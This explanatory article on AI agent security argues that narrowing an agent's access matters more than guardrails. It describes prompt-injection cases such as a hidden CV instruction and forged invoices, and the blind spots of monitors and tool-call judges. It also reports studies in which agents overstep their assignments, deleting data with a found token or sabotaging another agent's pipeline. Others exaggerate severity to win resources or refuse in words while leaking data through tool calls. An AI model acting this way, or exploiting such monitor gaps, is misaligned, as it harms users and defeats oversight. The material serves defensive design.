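# Why guardrails and policy layers cannot make up for excessive data access, authority or irreversible actions in AI agents

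## What guardrails, policy layers and excessive agency are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send email, query a database, run code or move money, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Developers usually surround an agent with checks meant to stop harmful actions: sentences in the model's instructions, classifiers that screen incoming or outgoing text, and ordinary code that allows or refuses particular operations. If these checks fail, the agent can do anything its accounts and keys permit, so an agent with a key to every customer record can disclose them all. Security engineers say an agent has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Much of the reasoning about excessive agency comes from work on shared computers done decades before language models.

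### How model output becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To make it an agent, a developer writes a program around it and gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To send a message, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the mail tool, the recipient and the body. The program carries out the call using a credential, a key or token that proves identity to the mail server. The credential's scope is the set of things it permits. The result goes back into the model's context, the text from which it generates its next output, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes this loop, in which each output helps to direct the next call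 to the model. One bad result early on can therefore steer everything after it.

Developers can place checks at several points along this path. The earliest is the prompt rule, a written instruction in the context such as "never delete data". Nothing enforces it except the model's tendency to comply. In its 2026 guidance, OWASP warns developers against using system prompts and other hidden context as the sole control for authorization, according to SC Media.

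A guardrail checks inputs, outputs or tool calls using a trained classifier, a model's judgment or pattern matching. It can screen an incoming email before the model reads it, a draft reply before it is sent, or a tool call before it runs. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends checking function calls before any action executes.

A policy layer is code outside the model that allows or refuses tool calls by fixed rules. For an assistant that handles email and payments, it might refuse any payment above a set amount. If the policy layer allows a call, the mail server or bank then applies its own permissions to the credential sent with the request.

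Guardrails and policy layers fail differently. A guardrail estimates, so it has a miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through) and a false-block rate (the share of acceptable actions it stops), and developers have to measure both. A policy layer always returns the same answer for the same call, and its failures come from its rules. If a rule allows email to colleagues, it also allows emailing a colleague the wrong person's medical file.

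In everyday use, people also apply "guardrail" to undo windows, role restrictions and approval steps. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, is quoted by the security vendor ReversingLabs telling developers to stop building guardrails, by which he means gates, approvals and policy engines. This looser sense covers measures that do different jobs. An undo window limits how much damage an action does, and a role restriction removes some actions altogether, while a classifier only makes a harmful action less likely to get through. Here, "guardrail" means only a classifier, a model's judgment or a pattern match.

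### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, while in indirect injection, an attacker without access to the system plants it in something the agent will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that instruction.

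David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because experienced web developers kept mistaking prompt injection for SQL injection, which they already knew how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's data separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the text of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token from all of them.

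Developers can mark which passages are data, run a detector over incoming text, or train a model to give priority to instructions. David C grants that these techniques can reduce the risk. But he argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language-model applications, told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed largely avoidable if developers took enough care, but he now considers it unavoidable.

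A successful prompt injection may make a chatbot give an embarrassing answer. When a system calls tools based on the model's output, David C treats the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This is the agent's worst-case loss, the most damage its access permits if every guardrail fails. A developer can work it out without knowing how an attack would work.

### Excessive agency and its three root causes

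OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, whatever caused the model to malfunction. It names three root causes, which the 2026 edition keeps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. All three are present in one of OWASP's example scenarios. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

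| Root cause | OWASP's example | Remedy for the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also modify and delete them | A tool that can only read mail |
| Excessive permissions | A tool for reading data logs in to the database with rights to update, insert and delete | A credential with read-only scope |
| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm | The user reviews each draft and presses "send" |

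Any one of the remedies would have stopped the forwarding, provided no other tool could send the data out, but some are stronger than others. The read-only credential works even if the plugin has a bug, because the mail server rejects any attempt to send. The read-only tool works only if the plugin's code does what the developer thinks it does. User review depends on a person reading carefully each time. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage without preventing the problem.

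Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 list, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, also in ReversingLabs, attributes the rise to deployment, since most early applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become normal.

Earlier editions based the ranking on practitioners' judgment alone, but the 2026 edition also used incident data. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to identify the 6,639 that were detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data could not overturn it, but a wide gap between the vote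 and the data could still move an entry by a tier.

So the ranking mostly records expert opinion, partly checked against incident data, which supports some entries more than others. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP explains this by saying that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. The security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says that, among the entries that changed rank, the vote and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Excessive agency's third place therefore arguably has firmer support than prompt injection's first place.

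Maccherone disputes the ranking. He argues that a system needs enough agency to repair itself, and that an organisation that restricts its agents for safety ends up with something less capable and less secure. This is a fair warning about software whose task is to maintain itself, but it hardly applies to the mailbox assistant, which gains nothing from being able to send mail. Whether agency is excessive depends on the task, and a repair agent's task may justify access that a summariser's does not.

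### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

OWASP's remedies apply two principles that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out for computers that many people used at once. One is least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its current task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder say its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege.

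Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it cannot keep relying on an earlier decision after someone's authority has changed. For agents, OWASP takes this to mean that downstream systems should validate each request against policy rather than leave the decision to the model. A policy layer that an agent can bypass does not meet this requirement. For example, a spending rule in the payment tool does not constrain an agent that can run code and read the payment service's key, because it can call the service directly.

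Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that access decisions should deny by default and list what to permit. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of things to forbid lets something through and may go unnoticed. Unlike a well-built policy layer, most guardrails don't follow this principle. A guardrail that looks for signs of harm works like a list of things to forbid, which makes it riskier.

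Checking every request is still not enough if the authority behind the requests is too broad. Hardy (1988) showed this in *The Confused Deputy* with a story he calls nearly true, from the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there, which included the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the file, so the billing information was lost.

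Every check in the story worked as written. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for each request. He called it a confused deputy because it served two masters and mixed up their authority. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies one file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and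 receive another from the user for the output.

An agent that reads email from strangers while holding its owner's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. Programmers can rewrite a compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but no rewrite of a language model reliably does the same, which is why David C calls these models "inherently confusable". He recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's message would then have only the tools one would give a stranger.

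### Three sources of harm

Agents do damage for different reasons, and a check aimed at one may be useless against another. In prompt injection, an attacker's instructions cause the damage. An agent can also do damage by making a mistake. Invicti imagines an assistant that reviews a codebase, reports a vulnerability that does not exist and files a critical ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours on. If the assistant had write access to production systems, the same error could lead it to change live software.

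The third source is an agent that exceeds its task. It may understand the request and have its facts right, but still take a step nobody authorised because it helps finish the job. For example, an agent asked to get a failing test to pass might change a setting that other teams rely on. An agent's deletion of data at the software company PocketOS is a relevant case. OWASP lists mistakes and injection as the common triggers of excessive agency and does not mention this one, though its definition is broad enough to include it.

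A detector that scans incoming text for planted instructions would not prevent the deletion in the second and third cases, because there are no such instructions to detect. A read-only credential prevents it in all three cases.

### Likelihood and severity

Suppose an agent attempts some harmful action in a fraction *p* of its tasks, its guardrails miss a fraction *m* of those attempts, and each missed attempt causes a loss *L*. The expected loss per task is then *p* × *m* × *L*. A better guardrail lowers *m*. Narrower access lowers *L*, and removing a tool the action requires reduces *p* to zero for that action.

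In an invented example, if one task in 1,000 goes wrong and the guardrails miss one harmful attempt in 20, then one task in 20,000 ends in harm. An agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day would cause harm every ten days on average. Few people would mind if the harm were a badly labelled message, but if it were the disclosure of a whole customer database, that miss rate would be far too high, and halving it would only extend the average wait to twenty days. The average also understates the risk when an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effect, because the first disclosure may already do more damage than the company can bear. The miss rate can also rise, because attackers can adjust their text until something gets through.

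A policy layer can act on either factor in the product. A rule that caps payments at a small sum lowers *L* if every payment has to pass through it, and in effect narrows access. A rule that admits nearly everything the credential permits leaves *L* almost unchanged. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth accordingly argues in ReversingLabs for focusing less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. David C goes further, saying that systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

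## Listing everything the agent could reach or do

*L* is the only one of the three factors in the expected loss that a developer can estimate before the agent runs. To estimate it, the developer assumes that every guardrail fails and lists what the agent's access would still permit. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a paper about enforcing policy outside the model, similarly treats the agent as untrusted, because an attacker, a malfunction or the normal course of a job could lead it to request anything its tools accept. The developer can count a limit in a policy layer only if the agent has no way around it.

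### The inventory

The list starts with the agent's tools. For each tool, the developer lists everything its credential permits, which is often more than the tool's description suggests. Scopes also tend to be broader than tasks. A scope such as `email.send` does not restrict the recipient, content or purpose, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. What the agent can reach also depends on whose credential it uses. Android Developers recommends that a model acting for a user have that user's permissions, not those of a broader app account. If the agent does use the app's account, the developer lists everything that account can do to every user.

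For each tool that reads data, the list should give the most the tool could return, even if the usual query asks for little. It should also include the network destinations the agent can contact, even indirectly, such as when a message it writes loads an image. If the agent can open files or run commands, the list should include any key stored where it can look and whatever that key permits. The agent that deleted data at PocketOS used a token it had found on disk. Mailboxes need the same search, because a password-reset message is in effect a credential for another account. If the agent can hand work to other agents, it may be able to use their access as well.

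An inventory goes out of date quickly. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a payment tool, or a provider may change what an existing tool does. Either change can extend the agent's reach without anyone deploying new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes one or lets the agent delegate. They also warn about shadow agents, which people run on shared keys or their own accounts without registering them. Heavy approval procedures encourage people to skip registration, so Surapani and colleagues want registering an agent to be easier than avoiding it.

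### Access held and access intended

The next step is to compare each entry with the agent's task. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses *P* for the set of actions the system permits and *D* for the smaller set that someone has assigned to the agent. Access control enforces *P*, while only instructions, review and convention keep the agent within *D*. Kanchi cites a case from the Cline coding project, where an agent whose only job was sorting issue reports shared credentials with the release pipeline. An attacker took over the agent by prompt injection, which led to an unauthorised release of a tool with millions of users.

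Kanchi thinks the gap between *P* and *D* is unavoidable because companies reassign work by the hour but revise permissions far more slowly. That is a fair description of large shared systems, where one account may serve a whole project. It is less convincing for an agent with a single, stable job. For example, an agent that sorts issue reports does not need a release credential.

Suppose a small company runs an assistant that reads its accounts mailbox, sends email to suppliers and pays their invoices. The table compares the access the assistant needs for its task with the access it has. All figures are illustrative.

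| Action | Access intended | Access held | Largest loss | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | New invoices and supplier replies | All 60,000 messages, including contracts, staff records and password resets | None until another action sends the data out | Nothing to reverse |
| Send email | Replies to 80 suppliers | Any address, any content | $2,000,000 if the whole mailbox gets out | No |
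| Pay invoices | The same 80 suppliers, up to $8,000 each | Any bank account, up to the full balance | $400,000 | Rarely, and only if the bank acts fast |
| Delete mail | None | Any message | $50,000 to reconstruct records | Yes, if there is a backup the assistant cannot reach |

The mailbox credential lets the assistant delete mail, which nobody wanted it to do. Reading and sending are both part of its job, and someone who reviewed them separately could reasonably approve both, since neither permission alone can leak the mailbox's contents. With both, anyone who can get the assistant to forward mail can obtain the whole mailbox. The credentials allow one bad session to do everything in the table, so the worst-case loss is the sum, $2,450,000, not counting losses from the other accounts that the password resets would open.

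### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent can then send the private data out. The invoice assistant has all three capabilities, and its mailbox alone supplies the first two, since it holds private messages and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories and publish proposed changes.

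Willison advises removing one of the three, and he thinks outward communication is usually the easiest to restrict. Restricting it still takes care, as several cases in his posts tagged *lethal-trifecta* show. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and the message could include images from an outside server, so opening it could leak data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could by default contact only a list of approved domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own API, where an attacker could also hold an account and collect uploaded files. The inventory should therefore record who can collect the data sent to each destination.

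Some models have become much harder to trick. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where automated checks replace most requests for human approval. None of 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded against three of Anthropic's 2026 models. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that the mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to run. He may be too pessimistic. This result is a reason to lower the estimate of how often theft will happen, but the $2,000,000 in the table stays the same until someone narrows the agent's access.

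The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. If the assistant pays a forged invoice, the company loses money without disclosing any data.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to cover such actions. It names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
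- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must validate its actions. The rule covers the forged invoice because paying an invoice changes state and the payment system is sensitive.

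Meta illustrates the rule with an Email-Bot much like the invoice assistant and shows how to remove each property. Without [A], the bot reads mail only from trusted senders. That would help the invoice assistant, though a criminal who had taken over a supplier's account would still get through. Without [B], the bot can't access anything sensitive, so the invoice assistant couldn't pay anyone. Removing [C] is the most practical choice here, because the assistant could still prepare emails and payments for a person to release. An agent can also switch configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose all outward communication before it opens internal data.

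Willison welcomed the rule in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, as in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but the rule now depends heavily on which systems the developer counts as sensitive, and the developer won't count a system that is missing from the inventory.

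Meta also says that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent complies with the rule because it reads only trusted material, but it can change production systems, so it could still delete a production database by mistake.

### Damage with no attacker

Kanchi tested whether agents would use access beyond what they had been assigned, without any planted text or instruction to interfere. Two copies of the same model shared a limited pool of machines, and each had to finish a software release by a deadline. Each copy's written instructions named its own release pipeline, but its account could also cancel or restart the other copy's pipeline.

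The experiment varied three conditions: whether the agent's reward depended on beating the other agent, whether interfering was on its list of possible actions, and whether it was told what interfering would achieve. Each combination ran 52 times for each of three models. With all three conditions present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When interfering was not on the list, no model did it in any run, although the tool was available throughout. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 runs. They mostly cited the harm to the other agent, and less often the limits of their own assignment.

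Agents with the same permissions behaved very differently depending on the model and the wording of a menu. A company may change either without reviewing access, so a permission still belongs in the inventory even if the agent has never misused it.

An agent can cause harm using only the access it was assigned. In Kanchi's second environment, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared escalation slot. A fixed-rule monitor and a model acting as judge each blocked every action an agent took on the other's incident. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, and neither defence detected this. Similarly, the invoice assistant could pay a genuine invoice early and leave too little in the account for wages.

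### Permissions that combine

Many systems check each tool call on its own. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that a series of permitted calls can still break the policy for the task as a whole. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent they ran on an open-weights model broke a policy on what the user had consented to disclose. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that checked the calls in combination eliminated the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure they tried, which they credit to the model's behaviour rather than any monitor.

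They also prove that some violations can't be detected from a single run. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if the same slot is a confidential interview. Both days are free, so either offer looks fine, and only comparing the two runs shows that the secret affected the answer. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must allow both offers, whatever model it uses. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, because its answer then can't depend on why the user is busy.

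Tracking what an agent has already done in a session catches much of the rest. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that checks each request against the agent's earlier actions and narrows the permissions passed to other agents. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. The agents' usefulness also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

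Permissions can also combine across agents. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Suppose the company restricts the invoice assistant to paying suppliers on an approved list, and a second agent can add suppliers to that list. Together they can pay a stranger, though neither could do so alone. Spera concedes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. To find them, a developer starts with the set of everything the agents hold, adds each capability whose prerequisites are all in the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is only as good as the developer's record of which capabilities enable which others. Of 900 tool-use sequences from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that required more than one capability at once, though such a dependency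 can be harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check.

Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines an agent's effective reach as its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A developer can use this definition to decide which agents to pool. Writing to a folder that another agent reads counts as influence, even if the two agents never exchange messages. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way because an agent that receives a task sends back results, which can carry instructions. This approach is deliberately pessimistic, so a path between two agents is a reason to look closer and doesn't prove that anyone could exploit it. The security team sets a threshold below which links don't count.

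Dividing access between agents can still help if little passes between them. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, gives the example of a private agent that can read a confidential project but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can browse the web. The private agent mails the researcher a question. If the private agent's messages are limited to *k* bytes in total, the researcher can leak at most *k* bytes about the project, however much it sends out, because it has no other source. The limit fails if the agents share files, or if the timing or number of messages carries information, unless the designer counts those routes too. The L3M runtime does not yet enforce such a limit.

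A company can take this inventory only for agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes between systems governed by one organisation, systems shared by several organisations under agreed rules, and systems on the open internet. An organisation can restrict every agent by its own decision only in a system it governs alone. If a supplier's agent answers the invoice assistant's emails, the company can't list what that agent can reach, so it has to treat anything sent to the agent as disclosed and anything received from it as untrusted.

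## Working out what each guardrail can see

The inventory lists what an agent could do if every check failed. For each harmful action on it, the developer can then work out which check has enough information to recognise the action, and whether that check runs before the action takes effect. Better training won't help a check that never receives the relevant facts, and a check that runs too late can only report the damage.

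Suppose someone emails a forged invoice to the invoice assistant. The model receives the text as the result of a mail-reading call. It outputs a payment call, the bank carries it out, and the assistant sends its user a short message about the payment. Each type of check covers a different part of this sequence.

| Check | What it observes | When it acts | Harms it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
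| Prompt rule | Nothing, because it is only text in the model's context | While the model generates its output | All of them; it can only make them less likely |
| Input filter | Text on its way to the model | Before the model reads the text, or at the same time | Mistakes and overreach that no incoming text asked for |
| Output filter | The agent's final reply | After the tool calls have run | Anything a tool call did that the reply doesn't mention |
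| Tool-call judge | The proposed call and whatever history the developer supplies | Before the call runs | Harm that depends on facts outside that history |
| Policy layer | The call's name and arguments, and any state it records | Before the call runs | Harm that no rule describes |

### Prompt rules and input filters

A prompt rule such as "pay only approved suppliers" can change what the model tends to do, sometimes by a lot, but it can't block a tool call the model makes.

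An input filter can't catch the agent's own mistakes, and it may miss a forged invoice, because the forgery can contain only what every invoice contains, including bank details. A filter that scans only the user's messages also misses indirect injection, which arrives in tool results. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four places to scan: user input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. In one of its examples, the developer scans for violent content only in the user input and final output, so such content can pass through tool calls and responses unchecked.

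A guardrail can also trigger too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, explains that input guardrails start alongside the model by default, to save time. The agent may therefore have already run tools when a guardrail triggers. With the invoice assistant, a payment could go out before the guardrail finishes its check. Developers can change a setting so that the guardrail finishes before the model starts, and they should do so for an agent that moves money.

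### Output filters

An output filter works well for a chatbot, but an agent usually writes its final reply after its tool calls. By the time the filter checks "I've paid the invoice", the money has left the account, and removing the sentence doesn't reverse the payment.

When several agents work in a chain, OpenAI's kit runs input guardrails only on the first agent and output guardrails only on the agent that produces the final reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The kit has tool guardrails for this purpose, but they cover only custom tools that a developer attaches them to. They do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying code patches. An agent that can run shell commands can do a great deal, so a developer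 should compare the inventory with these exceptions before relying on the guardrails.

### Tool-call judges

A tool-call judge is a model that examines each proposed call before it runs. Claude Code has one, and in August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the judge would replace most approval prompts by default on several plans.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why. Hostile text enters through tool results, so leaving them out keeps planted instructions from reaching the judge directly. Leaving out the prose keeps the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action. Anthropic also tested a judge that received both, and it did worse on real cases in which the agent had overstepped. A judge that received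 only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

However, the judge can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, which seems reasonable for coding, because posting secret keys to an unfamiliar server looks wrong whatever prompted it. The same design would work poorly for the invoice assistant. The judge would receive the instruction "pay this week's invoices" and a call with an account number, and it couldn't distinguish a forged number from a real one.

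Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without sending them to the judge, since a user can review those edits through version control. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them, but it only adds a warning to the agent's context.

Even with the right information, a judge can misread what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

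### Policy layers

A policy layer applies its rules exactly, but only to the facts it receives. When Microsoft introduced a specification for agent policies in June 2026, it gave the example of a token for the messaging service Slack. Using the token to post a meeting summary is fine, but the same post becomes dangerous if the agent has just read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks whether the credential allows the call, but not what the agent read earlier.

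Microsoft's specification lets a developer apply policies at eight points in an agent's run, including before and after each tool call. Each evaluation is independent of the others, so the program that hosts the agent has to supply the earlier calls, the sensitivity of the data read so far and any approvals. If the developer leaves out the record of what the agent has read, no rule can take the confidential document into account.

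The layer may also see only part of the action itself. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that tracks where data came from, notes that a check on tool calls can observe a proposed call but miss further effects created by the processes it starts or by a remote service. For example, a call may run a script that contacts a server the call's arguments don't name.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

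*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse to carry them out through tool calls. The tests, run in February 2026, covered six models that were then current, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used simulated tools for six domains, such as finance and law, with seven scenarios per domain in which a user asks for forbidden data or actions. The experiment also varied the system prompt, the phrasing of the request and the enforcement of rules on tool calls, and produced 17,420 usable data points.

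Fixed code checked whether a run included a forbidden tool call, and pattern matching checked whether the model's final reply was a refusal. A run with both counted as a gap between words and actions. Even when the system prompt told the model to verify that each action was authorised before calling any tool, this gap appeared in 219 runs, or about one in twenty of the harmful requests, and in all six models. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs.

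Some of these runs are less serious than they sound. A model that queries patient records and then declines to repeat them gets the same score as one that claims to refuse while sending the records elsewhere. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the forbidden query is itself the violation. I think that is the right standard for judging output filters, because a monitor that counts refusals as successes would record every one of these runs as safe. They also found GPT-5.2 replies that replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" while the tool call's arguments contained the real values.

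In the experiment, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the difference between the models came from how often they used any tools. Among runs with at least one tool call under the neutral prompt, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls across the models.

When a policy layer blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results, leaks of personal data into the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. The rate of attempts did not detectably change, although the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. The design made this second result almost inevitable, because the first sign of enforcement was usually a refused call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. So the experiment can't show whether models would learn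 to stop making forbidden calls, but it shows that blocking reduces harm without changing the model's behaviour.

A model may even rely on access controls to stop a request it suspects. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four production secrets, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The policy layer blocked the reads. If the developer had been relying on the model to be careful, neither the model nor the access controls would have stopped the reads.

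In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat will also refuse it when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. One version was plain chat, one gave the model tools, and one gave it tools and added pressure or manipulative framing. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, and checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions.

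Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version, depending on the model. With adversarial framing, the share reached 66% for Qwen3-14B, the worst of the five models. Safety instructions lowered the share for every model, but it was still 39% for Qwen3-14B in the ordinary version. Command R 7B had the lowest share, 10%, which reflects how rarely it called tools rather than good judgment. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

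The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may behave better. But developers can't assume that chat refusal rates carry over to tool use, since Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B both refused about three quarters of harmful chat requests but differed by a factor of two on the tool versions.

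Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were present, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe run was compared with a safe one, the strength of the activity correctly identified the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. A developer with access to a model's internals could use this as a warning signal, but it works less well as a control. When the researchers restored the activity to its chat level, most unsafe calls remained in four of the models. Where unsafe calls did disappear, the model had usually stopped using tools rather than made a safer call.

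### Rules that a check can enforce in advance

Checks on tool calls run early enough to prevent harm, but there are some rules that none of them can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a check that must allow or refuse each irreversible action before it happens. To enforce a rule, the check must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Without the second requirement, a check that refused every action would count as enforcing the rule.

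Ray proves that such a check can enforce a rule only if every violation can be detected from the actions so far. There must be a definite moment when an action would break the rule, whatever happens afterwards. The check also needs enough memory to recognise that moment, and correct answers to any factual question the rule depends on. Ray's example is an assistant for email and payments, and its rules are easy to apply to the invoice assistant.

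**A payment cap.** Suppose no supplier may receive more than $8,000 in a day. The check keeps a daily total for each supplier. If a supplier has already received $5,000 that day and the assistant proposes another $4,000, the check refuses the payment because the total would reach $9,000. The check needs a trusted clock, because an agent that could set the date could start a new total at any time. It also needs a policy on failed payments. *Agenra*, a language for agent permissions (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), subtracts each attempt from the allowance before the tool runs and doesn't restore it after a failure, since a payment that returned an error may still have gone through.

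**No sending after the user revokes access.** The check only needs to store whether the user has revoked access, and it blocks every message once they have. Like the cap, this rule can be enforced exactly, as long as the check receives the revocation and the assistant has no other way to send messages.

**No personal data to outsiders.** Any violation would be visible in the message itself, so timing isn't a problem. The check can tell exactly from the recipient's address whether it belongs to the company. It is harder to tell whether the text contains personal data. A line such as "Priya is back on Monday, after her operation" reveals medical information without a name field or an identity number. Detecting this takes a classifier or a model, which will miss some violations and block some acceptable messages, as also happened in Ray's experiments. The company could make the rule exact by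 banning all mail to outsiders, but then the assistant couldn't answer suppliers.

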